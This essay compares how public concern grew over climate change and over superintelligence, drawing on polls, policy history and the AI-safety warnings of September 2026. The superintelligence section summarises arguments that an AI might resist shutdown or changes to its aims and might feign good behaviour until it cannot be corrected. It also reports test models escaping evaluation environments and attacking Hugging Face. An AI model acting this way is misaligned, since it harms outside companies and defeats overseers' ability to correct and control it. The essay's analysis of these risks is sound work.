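Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the weather as a hobby, revived the theory in 1938. He added a claim that other people could check, arguing from old measurements that the world had warmed and that carbon dioxide had risen by about 10 percent in a century. He estimated that doubling the gas would add 2°C, and he too welcomed this, because it would delay the return of the glaciers. Most meteorologists did not trust his data. They had some reason, since later research attributed most of the warming before 1940 to natural causes.

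The checking was done in the 1950s, much of it with military funding. Weapons engineers needed to know how infrared radiation travels through air, and their measurements showed that carbon dioxide and water vapour do not block exactly the same wavelengths. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass used the new data in a computer calculation that treated the atmosphere layer by layer, and found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3 to 4°C. His calculation ignored clouds, but it refuted Ångström's objection.

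The following year, Roger Revelle, an oceanographer in California, found that the ocean's surface water could take up only about a tenth as much carbon dioxide as a simple calculation suggested. The gas makes seawater more acidic, which drives some of it back into the air. The surface water would also need centuries to mix with the deep ocean. Revelle explained this so obscurely that even Callendar did not follow it. Two meteorologists in Sweden, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, explained it clearly in 1959 and predicted that carbon dioxide would rise by about 25 percent by 2000.

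Nobody had yet shown reliably that carbon dioxide was increasing in the atmosphere. Revelle hired Charles David Keeling, who took very precise readings in Antarctica and on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, far from factories and forests. By 1960 Keeling had two full years of Antarctic data, which showed that the level had risen.

These results established that carbon dioxide was accumulating and that it should warm the planet, but not by how much. In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent judgement. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, reviewed the available computer models and estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount, so their estimate amounts to

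eventual warming = 3°C × log₂(C / C₀)

where C₀ is the original concentration and C the new one. The panel put the concentration before industry at about 290 parts per million and the 1979 level at 334, which gives an eventual warming of about 0.6°C. That would have been hard to tell apart from natural variation, and the oceans would delay it by decades. The danger lay in the growth of fuel use. If it continued at 4 percent a year, carbon dioxide would double by about 2030, whereas constant use would put this off until well into the twenty-second century.

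The delay also meant that people might not see clear warming until much more was unavoidable. In a foreword, the meteorologist Verner Suomi warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

### Heat, drought and the summer of 1988

Pollsters began asking about climate change around 1980, and the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2025) gives the early results. In April 1980, 65 percent of Americans said that rising carbon dioxide and the changes it might bring to the weather were a "very" or "somewhat" serious problem. But in May 1981, only 38 percent said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect. Some people may have known of the problem without recognising the term, but many of those who called it serious had probably first heard of it from the interviewer.

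News coverage grew for a few years and then shrank. In 1981 the *New York Times* put the greenhouse effect on its front page for the first time, in a story based on work by the NASA climate scientist James Hansen. Two years later the Environmental Protection Agency warned of possibly catastrophic warming, and within days the National Academy of Sciences published a much calmer report. The apparent disagreement was newsworthy, but by 1984 there were fewer stories, and many activists had turned their attention to nuclear weapons.

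Hansen told a Senate committee in November 1987 that major warming was certain, but reporters paid little attention. He suggested to Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that a hearing might work better in hot weather. They scheduled the next one for 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, and Washington had its hottest 23 June yet, or close to it. Hansen said he was 99 percent confident that a long-term warming trend was under way, and strongly suspected the greenhouse effect was the cause. This time his testimony made front pages and television news.

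The two hearings come close to a natural experiment. Hansen gave much the same message at both, and the expert evidence cannot have changed very much in the seven months between them. The main difference was the weather. Some reporters wrongly thought Hansen was blaming the drought itself on greenhouse gases, which probably helped the story spread. Several respected scientists thought he had claimed more than the evidence supported.

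In 1988, major American newspapers each printed about twenty articles on global climate change, up from about two a year. Forest fires in Yellowstone and a conference in Toronto, where scientists called for cuts in emissions, kept the issue in the news through the summer. In September, 58 percent of Americans said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect, and a different pollster found 79 percent in 1989. Members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills.

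A decade of news about acid rain, nuclear winter and the ozone hole had also prepared people to believe that human activity could damage the whole atmosphere. The public took up the issue when specialists broadly agreed that warming was coming but did not yet agree that it had begun. In informal surveys a few years later, only a modest majority of climate scientists thought it very probable that global warming had begun.

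### Worry and priority since 1989

Gallup has asked Americans since May 1989 how much they personally worry about climate change. Gallup (2014) gives the earlier figures, and *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* gives the latest.

| Date of poll | Worry a great deal | Worry a fair amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1989 | 35% | 28% | 63% |
| April 1991 | 35% | 27% | 62% |
| October 1997 | 24% | 26% | 50% |
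| April 2000 | 40% | 32% | 72% |
| March 2004 | 26% | 25% | 51% |
| March 2008 | 37% | 29% | 66% |
| March 2011 | 25% | 26% | 51% |
| March 2014 | 34% | 22% | 56% |
| March 2026 | 44% | 22% | 66% |

Gallup first asked about "the 'greenhouse effect' or global warming", later about "global warming" alone, and now about "global warming or climate change". The first change made little difference. In 2009 Gallup gave each of the first two wordings to half its sample, and the totals were identical. Small changes in the results also mean little, because the share who worried a great deal rose from 28 to 34 percent between two polls a month apart in 1999.

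The total for 2026 is only three points higher than in 1989, but Americans have moved towards both ends of the scale. More now worry a great deal, and the share who do not worry at all has risen from 12 to 23 percent.

Worry about climate change fell after 1991, 2000 and 2008. Many people blamed the last fall on the recession, arguing that people have a "finite pool of worry" and that worry about jobs had left less for the climate. The pandemic provides some evidence against this. Sisco and colleagues (2023), cited by the American Institute of Physics, found that as attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change dropped but worry about it did not. Another possible cause of the fall after 2008 was the release, in late 2009, of e-mails stolen from British climate researchers, which bloggers presented as proof of fraud. Several investigations found the research sound, but newspapers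 gave these findings less space than the accusations. Worry had started to fall before the e-mails were released, so they can explain only part of the decline.

An essay in Common Dreams (2009) argued that American opinion on global warming had hardly changed through good and bad economic times and through heavy and light media coverage. That is roughly right about the long-run average, but the total share of Americans who worried about it had already ranged from 50 to 72 percent.

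Since 2017, at least 40 percent of Americans have worried a great deal about global warming in every year except 2023, when 39 percent did. Other polls also find that most Americans accept the basic science. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2026) found that 68 percent of 1,068 adults thought global warming was happening and 16 percent thought it was not. The previous autumn, the same survey series found 72 and 13 percent (George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication). In a February 2026 YouGov poll, 59 percent thought human activity was changing the climate, and nearly half expected to live to see catastrophic effects.

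The share of Americans who follow climate change closely or consider it a top priority has never come close to these figures. When Gallup asks for the country's most important problem, usually no more than a few percent name the environment or the climate. Around the time of the Kyoto conference in 1997, about one American in ten followed the news on global warming very closely, though television carried more than 200 stories on it in three months. In January 2023, 37 percent told Pew that climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress, which placed it 17th among 21 issues.

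Climate change does not lead the list of Americans' environmental worries. In 2008 it ranked low among the twelve problems that Gallup asked about. Among this year's results, the Miami Herald (2026) reports that half of Americans worried a great deal about polluted rivers and lakes, 46 percent about the environmental impact of AI data centres, and 44 percent about climate change. The gap between the last two is within sampling error, but climate change became a public issue more than thirty years earlier.

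### How the parties split

In 2001, 52 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats told Gallup that human pollution was the main cause of rising temperatures. By 2026 the figures were 28 and 90 percent. The parties have diverged similarly on whether the effects of global warming have already begun.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
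| 2010 | 70% | 42% | 28 points |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

Democrats now account for most of the worry about climate change. Since 2017, an average of 69 percent of Democrats have worried a great deal about it, up from 49 percent between 2009 and 2016. The Republican average fell from 15 to 11 percent over the same periods, and the figure reached a record low of 6 percent in 2026. Some of this widening gap may come from people changing parties rather than changing their minds. Pew found a similar division over policy in March 2026, when 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

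Companies that sold or depended on fossil fuels tried to create doubt. In 1989 large oil and car companies, among others, set up the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars opposing action on emissions. It paid for advertisements and videos and supported the few scientists who rejected the mainstream view. Between 1989 and 1992 the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, published reports that attributed recent warming to the Sun and predicted that the planet would cool. The prediction was wrong, but the reports impressed the administration of the first President Bush. Journalists added to the doubt by giving sceptics about as much attention as the scientific consensus in more than half the articles on the subject in four leading newspapers from 1988 to 2004.

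The timing suggests that this campaign did not divide voters by itself. In 2001, after twelve years of it, most Republicans still accepted that people were causing the warming. Party leaders seem to have mattered more. In 1997 President Clinton campaigned for a treaty at Kyoto, and surveys before and after found almost no change in overall opinion but a wider gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, supported a cap on emissions. By 2010 nearly all Republican politicians either rejected the science or avoided taking a position, and most of the widening shown in the table came after that.

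Most people cannot check climate science for themselves and lose nothing immediately by being wrong, so they have good reason to follow politicians they already trust. But industry money could have had much of its effect on public opinion through those politicians, and polls cannot separate its influence from theirs.

Britain offers a partial test. It also had newspapers hostile to climate policy, including Rupert Murdoch's, but its Conservative leaders accepted the science. Margaret Thatcher warned about greenhouse gases in a speech in September 1988, and later Conservatives criticised Labour governments for doing too little. Only a handful of members of Parliament voted against the Climate Change Act of 2008, which set legally binding limits on emissions. In 2019 a Conservative government tightened the act's 2050 target to net zero. The same kind of press coverage therefore produced a much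 weaker split where the main right-wing party's leaders accepted the science. Leadership was not the only difference, because fossil fuel companies also had less influence over policy in most other rich countries than in the United States. The agreement between British parties has since weakened, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the 2008 act.

### Treaties, laws and emissions

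If public worry drove policy, important decisions would tend to follow periods of high worry. The table lists the main international and American decisions alongside the nearest Gallup figure and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. The emissions figures are rounded estimates from the Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists.

| Year | Decision | Americans who worried a great deal | World emissions, billion tonnes |
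|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | UN climate convention | 35% (1991) | 23 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24% | 24 |
| 2001 | President Bush rejects Kyoto | 33% | 26 |
| 2009 | House passes a cap on emissions, and the Copenhagen talks fail | 33% | 32 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 34% (2014) | 35 |
| 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act | At least 40% | 37 |
| 2025 | Congress cuts back the 2022 act | At least 40% | 38 |

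The 1992 convention fits the theory best. Governments created a scientific panel on climate change in the same year as Hansen's testimony and adopted a treaty four years later. But American negotiators made sure the treaty contained no binding limits on emissions.

The Kyoto Protocol did not closely track public concern. Diplomats agreed on binding cuts for rich countries when American worry was at its lowest point in the Gallup series. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any treaty that would harm the economy or exempt developing countries, and Clinton never submitted Kyoto for ratification. George W. Bush rejected it when 63 percent of Americans worried at least a fair amount, and he faced little political backlash. According to the American Institute of Physics, most people wanted something done about global warming, but not if it cost money or required much change.

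The Paris negotiators wanted an agreement that an American president could join without Senate approval, so they let each country choose its own target and attached no penalties. President Trump has withdrawn the United States from the agreement twice.

Emissions rose almost continuously and were about 70 percent higher in 2025 than in 1988, mainly because of growth in China and other developing economies. Worry in rich countries did not stop the rise, but this does not prove that the policies failed, since emissions might have risen further without them.

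### Did public concern drive policy?

The Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law, shows how several causes can work together. Between 2017 and 2021, the share of American adults researchers classed as "alarmed" about global warming rose from 18 to 33 percent. In 2019, several million people around the world joined a strike led by students. Democratic candidates for president then debated climate policy at length, and the party made it a priority when it won power. Without that pressure there would probably have been no bill. But every Republican in Congress voted against it, and Democrats controlled the Senate by a single vote, so its contents depended on what Joe Manchin, a senator from the coal state of West Virginia, would accept. He would not support penalties for power companies that used too much fossil fuel, and the final act relied mostly on tax credits for clean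 energy.

Three years later a Republican Congress cut back many of the credits, although national worry was close to its record high. Few voters who worried about the climate were going to vote Republican, so Republican legislators had little reason to fear them. Concern concentrated in one party can therefore lead to a law when that party governs but do little to protect the law once the party loses power.

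There is also a strong case that cheaper technology helped reduce emissions. The cost of solar power fell by about 85 percent between 2010 and 2019. Texas produces more wind power than any other state, and its Republican leaders could see that it was profitable without worrying about the climate. American emissions have fallen by about a fifth since their peak in the mid-2000s, largely because power companies replaced coal with cheap natural gas from shale. British emissions began to fall in the 1990s for a similar reason, well before the 2008 act.

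Solar panels needed government help to become cheap, however. In 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices to anyone who sold solar electricity to the grid. The coalition behind the policy included the Green Party, which had won 6.7 percent of the vote. German demand encouraged manufacturers, especially in China, to build larger factories and learn to make panels for less. A committed minority with a share of power contributed more to this success than the average level of worry about climate change did.

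Mass concern put climate change on the agenda and gave politicians a reason to spend time on it. But party control, bargaining among a few leaders and the price of alternatives to fossil fuels had more influence on when governments acted and what they did.

### Climate change on the four levels

| Level | Climate change in the United States |
|---|---|
| Awareness | 38% in 1981, 58% in September 1988 and 79% in 1989; now close to universal |
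| Prompted concern | A majority in almost every poll since 1980, and 66% in 2026 |
| Salience | Low among the general public, though much higher among Democrats |
| Political pressure | Strong, with mass protest, large donations and lobbying, but organised opponents have matched or outspent it for most of the period |

How long the idea took to reach the public depends on where the count starts. A majority of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect by September 1988, 92 years after Arrhenius's calculation. But Arrhenius and Callendar both thought a warmer world would be pleasant. In the late 1950s, Plass and Revelle began to warn that warming might be a serious problem. Counting from those warnings, the idea took only about 30 years, and counting from the 1979 report, it took nine. Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, another 34 years later.

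## Superintelligence: from specialist worry to majority concern

I. J. Good, the mathematician who first set out the idea of superintelligence, was as hopeful about it as Arrhenius was about a warmer world. Good had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. In 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were worried that AI could threaten human survival.

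### How a machine could get out of control

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

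The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how hard each improvement is. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor, and each new machine works twice as fast as the one before. If every improvement is equally hard, the designs take a year, then six months, then three months, and they are all finished within two years, however many there are. But if each improvement is four times as hard as the last, the designs take one year, then two, then four, and the tenth takes 512 years. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which case is closer to the truth.

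Whether a very capable machine would be dangerous depends on its aims. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave detailed reasons to doubt that those aims would match people's own. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any aim, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind. He also argued that almost any aim gives a machine reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing its aims. A superintelligence built to make paperclips might take the materials and energy that people need to live, even if it had no hostility towards them.

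Bostrom argued that developers could not rely on finding and correcting a system's bad aims by testing it while it was weak, because a clever enough system would have a reason to behave well until nobody could correct it. Many AI researchers considered the subject a distraction. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

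### From a small circle to a call for prohibition

Films introduced the public to the idea of dangerous machines long before Bostrom did. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew, and *The Terminator* (1984) showed machines at war with humanity. Most people in rich countries have therefore come across the idea of a murderous machine, but knowing a film's plot doesn't mean they know Good's argument.

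Serious concern stayed within a small circle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build superintelligence sooner. Within a few years he had decided that one built without great care would probably be disastrous, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to preventing that. Most of his early readers found him online, and many were also interested in cryonics and nanotechnology.

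Bostrom's book became a best-seller and carried the idea beyond that circle. Elon Musk recommended it to his followers, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. In a Monmouth University poll the following year, 44 percent of Americans said they were worried that intelligent machines might one day threaten humanity's existence. No AI system could yet hold a convincing conversation, so people had little besides warnings and films to base their fears on.

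OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which let people try a capable AI system for themselves. When Monmouth repeated its question in January 2023, 55 percent were worried. In March, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter that asked researchers to pause work on the largest systems for six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Two of the most respected AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whereas cryonicists never received comparable support from cryobiologists.

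In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods, because developers who train AI systems cannot choose what those systems will end up pursuing. A month later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

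The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 percent said superhuman AI should not be built until it is proved safe, or should never be built. An organisation campaigning for a ban commissioned the poll, and the question measured what people would allow rather than how much they cared about it.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data (TechSpot, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction*, 2026). He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling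 with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were trying to win the race because they did not trust any rival to be as responsible.

Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time two people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger leads its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He wrote that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He also admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported this admission the next morning. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote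 that its more senior employees were more worried than the others.

Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and it was closer to expert opinion than it sounded. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10 percent chance when asked specifically about humans losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is still considerably more alarming than the survey's, because it covers only "the next decade" and the survey questions set no deadline.

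The warnings also followed real incidents. Models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing had taken actions nobody had authorised, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marks wrote that models from several developers had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments and into real-world companies". In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents, though OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

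These statements do not fit very well with sceptics' long-held suspicion that AI companies call their products dangerous to advertise how powerful they are. Coxon gave up his job to make his statement. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and a senior employee's admission that the company had no plan for its most dangerous product was unlikely to reassure investors.

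Coxon's post got 104 million views within a day, according to Hopkins's newsletter article *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026). A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several.

### Comparing the polls

Polls that month found that most Americans worried about AI, but coverage gave the impression that the warnings had terrified the country. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), probably describing the same poll, said that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, which people can do without being terrified. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models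 acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival.

In April 2023 YouGov found that 46 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race. The later figure is 27 points higher, but the table shows why the difference should not be reported as a rise. Besides the polls already mentioned, the table includes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, a survey of voters in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

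| Date | Pollster | Americans asked | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Monmouth | 805 adults | Worry that AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 1,000 adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% (18% very, 28% somewhat) |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | 4,415 adults | Whether AI could threaten humanity's future | 61% |
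| May–June 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | YouGov | Liberals and conservatives | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| September 2026 | CBS News | Adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
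| October 2026 | AP-NORC | Adults | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% |

Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival. A Reuters/Ipsos poll with similarly loose wording found 61 percent agreement in May 2023. Comparing 73 percent with that figure is fairer than comparing it with 46 percent, although the pollsters and their exact questions differ.

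Careless comparison of polls can also make concern appear to have fallen. In April 2023, 44 percent of respondents told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Three years later, only 27 percent of voters polled by The Argument called extinction likely. Anyone who compared the two figures directly would conclude that fear had collapsed just as AI became far more capable.

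YouGov checked whether the order of its questions had affected the answers. Earlier in April 2023, it had asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, after asking about machines overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI research. Readers complained that this order might have frightened people. YouGov then asked a new sample about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and asked about a pause afterwards. In both polls, a total of 46 percent were concerned.

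Before the second survey named any causes, 43 percent of respondents were concerned about the human race ending, slightly fewer than were later concerned about AI ending it. Anyone concerned about AI ending the human race should also be concerned about it ending, so naming AI must have made the danger more vivid. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, far behind nuclear weapons and world war, which each worried 66 percent. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55 percent chose nuclear war.

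Even the word "concerned" is ambiguous. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that some people will factor in how likely they think the disaster is and others may not. A respondent who gives AI a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone might reasonably answer "very concerned" or "not very concerned".

The safest way to find a trend is to compare answers to a question one pollster has repeated. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that such series are scarce because most surveys of opinion on AI are taken only once. Monmouth has one, which rose from 44 to 55 percent between 2015 and 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides another, comparing 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and barely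 changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. If about a quarter of adults are liberals, their change alone would raise the national total by roughly five points.

The increase is real but modest, and two polls taken three years apart cannot show whether the September warnings caused it. Quinnipiac polled at a shorter interval, though on a broader question. In late September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. The rogue agents and Coxon's resignation therefore seem to have had little effect on people's general opinion of AI, though this question did not measure fears of extinction.

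By January 2023 at the latest, most poll respondents expressed concern about superintelligence when asked about it, if Monmouth's wording is the standard. That was 58 years after Good's article, about two decades after Yudkowsky began to warn about superintelligence, and less than nine years after Bostrom's book.

### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, liberals were more worried than conservatives by 17 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar division later that month, when 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Party views on climate change took nine years, from 2001 to 2010, to move apart by a comparable amount.

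The people giving the warnings may be part of the reason. The research firm Engagious (2026) tested arguments for AI regulation on the public, and at first told people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. However, Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

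In July, 51 percent of respondents told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. The widening gap between the parties over extinction could be an early stage of a division like the one over climate change, but it could also close again if Republican leaders took up the subject.

### Believing in extinction without making it a priority

People can think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct without making it a priority. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 percent thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

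These figures imply that about 60 of the roughly 810 voters who thought extinction likely prioritised AI, since about 750 did not. About 180 voters prioritised AI in all, so the other 120 came from the 2,200 or so who did not call extinction likely. That is roughly one in fourteen of the voters who thought extinction likely, compared with one in eighteen of everyone else. Rounding could shift these numbers a good deal, but thinking that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made people only slightly more likely to treat it as an important issue. About two-thirds of those who prioritised AI must have had some other reason.

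Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls did not show how much Republicans would suffer from the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI important to voters. Their poll offers some support for this view. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already had the most effect.

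Another possible explanation is that many people who call extinction likely have a distant century in mind, which would make it reasonable for them to vote on more immediate concerns such as food prices. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 51 percent thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, while 18 percent said so about the next ten. Answering a poll also takes little effort, so some of the 27 percent may never have thought about the matter outside the survey.

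Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for voters. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in that year's midterm elections. Six percent picked AI or data centres, and 93 percent picked inflation and the cost of living.

The Argument and Punchbowl News both ran their surveys before September. Polls from the following weeks show little sign that the warnings changed the order of priorities.

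| Date in 2026 | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September – 4 October | Pew | 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote |
| Early October | YouGov | Inflation reached a new high as the top issue |
| 8–12 October | AP-NORC | About 80% of registered voters wanted Congress to make living costs a high priority, about 70% the Iran war, and about 40% new AI laws |
| 29 October | Gallup | The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities |

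The Pew results are from *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026). The others are from *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (YouGov, 2026), *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026), and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

The 40 percent who wanted AI laws in AP-NORC's poll is far higher than the 6 percent in The Argument's. The September warnings could have caused some of the gap, but differences in the questions probably explain most of it. AP-NORC's respondents could call as many issues as they liked a high priority, whereas The Argument's had to choose two. Even so, the 40 percent matched the share who wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration and exceeded the roughly 30 percent who wanted to end military aid to Israel.

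None of these October results measures fear of extinction, so they cannot show whether that fear lasted past September. But AP-NORC found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, which suggests that a more general unease was still widespread a month after Coxon resigned.

### Jobs, misuse, children and data centres

A person may want tighter rules on AI without thinking about superintelligence. When Quinnipiac asked which danger concerned people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The poll took place only weeks after the reports of rogue agents, which should have favoured the second answer. Many of the 73 percent who feared for human survival may therefore have been thinking of terrorists, criminals or governments using powerful software.

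Extinction also ranks below more familiar concerns. YouGov asked the same group of Americans the same question about several dangers, but the question covered technology in general, so its figures do not isolate AI.

| Possible effect of technology | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | 84% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 83% |
| Harm to children's development | 79% |
| Government surveillance | 76% |
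| The end of the human race | 41% |

Only 14 percent were very concerned about technology ending the human race. People who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned as everyone else, at 43 percent.

Fear of losing a job to technology is growing, but from a low base. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. That figure covers workers' own jobs, and people tend to worry more about employment in the country as a whole. When Gallup (2026) asked in May for the most important problem facing the country, 1 percent named unemployment or jobs, while 15 percent named the cost of living.

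Data centres are different because a council can refuse them. Pew found that 61 percent of voters disliked elected officials who supported building them nearby, and 8 percent liked such officials. Among Republican voters, 44 percent disliked such officials and 14 percent liked them, so the opposition crosses party lines more easily than fear of extinction does. Those voters may be objecting to noise or electricity bills, and a developer could satisfy many of them by building somewhere else, which would do nothing about superintelligence.

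People with these separate worries can still support the same policies. Engagious found that people backed six proposals for regulating AI whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The proposals it tested included an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and stronger controls on chip exports. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, more than the 73 percent who were concerned about human survival. Forty-seven percent wanted companies to slow development, and another 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

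This makes it hard to read support for AI rules as a measure of concern about superintelligence. A legislator who promised to protect children from chatbots could satisfy many of the people in these polls without restricting the companies' most advanced research.

### Britain, China and elsewhere

Americans are among the more worried people in the world about AI. In a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, compared with a median of 34 percent across the countries and 16 percent in South Korea. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed the warnings of September 2026, shows that worry has also grown in Britain.

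China did not take part in the Pew survey, but Ipsos included it in a 2024 survey of 32 countries. In that survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Some may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. But only a very large bias could explain a 44-point gap, and respondents in other Asian countries with different political systems, such as Indonesia and Thailand, gave similar answers.

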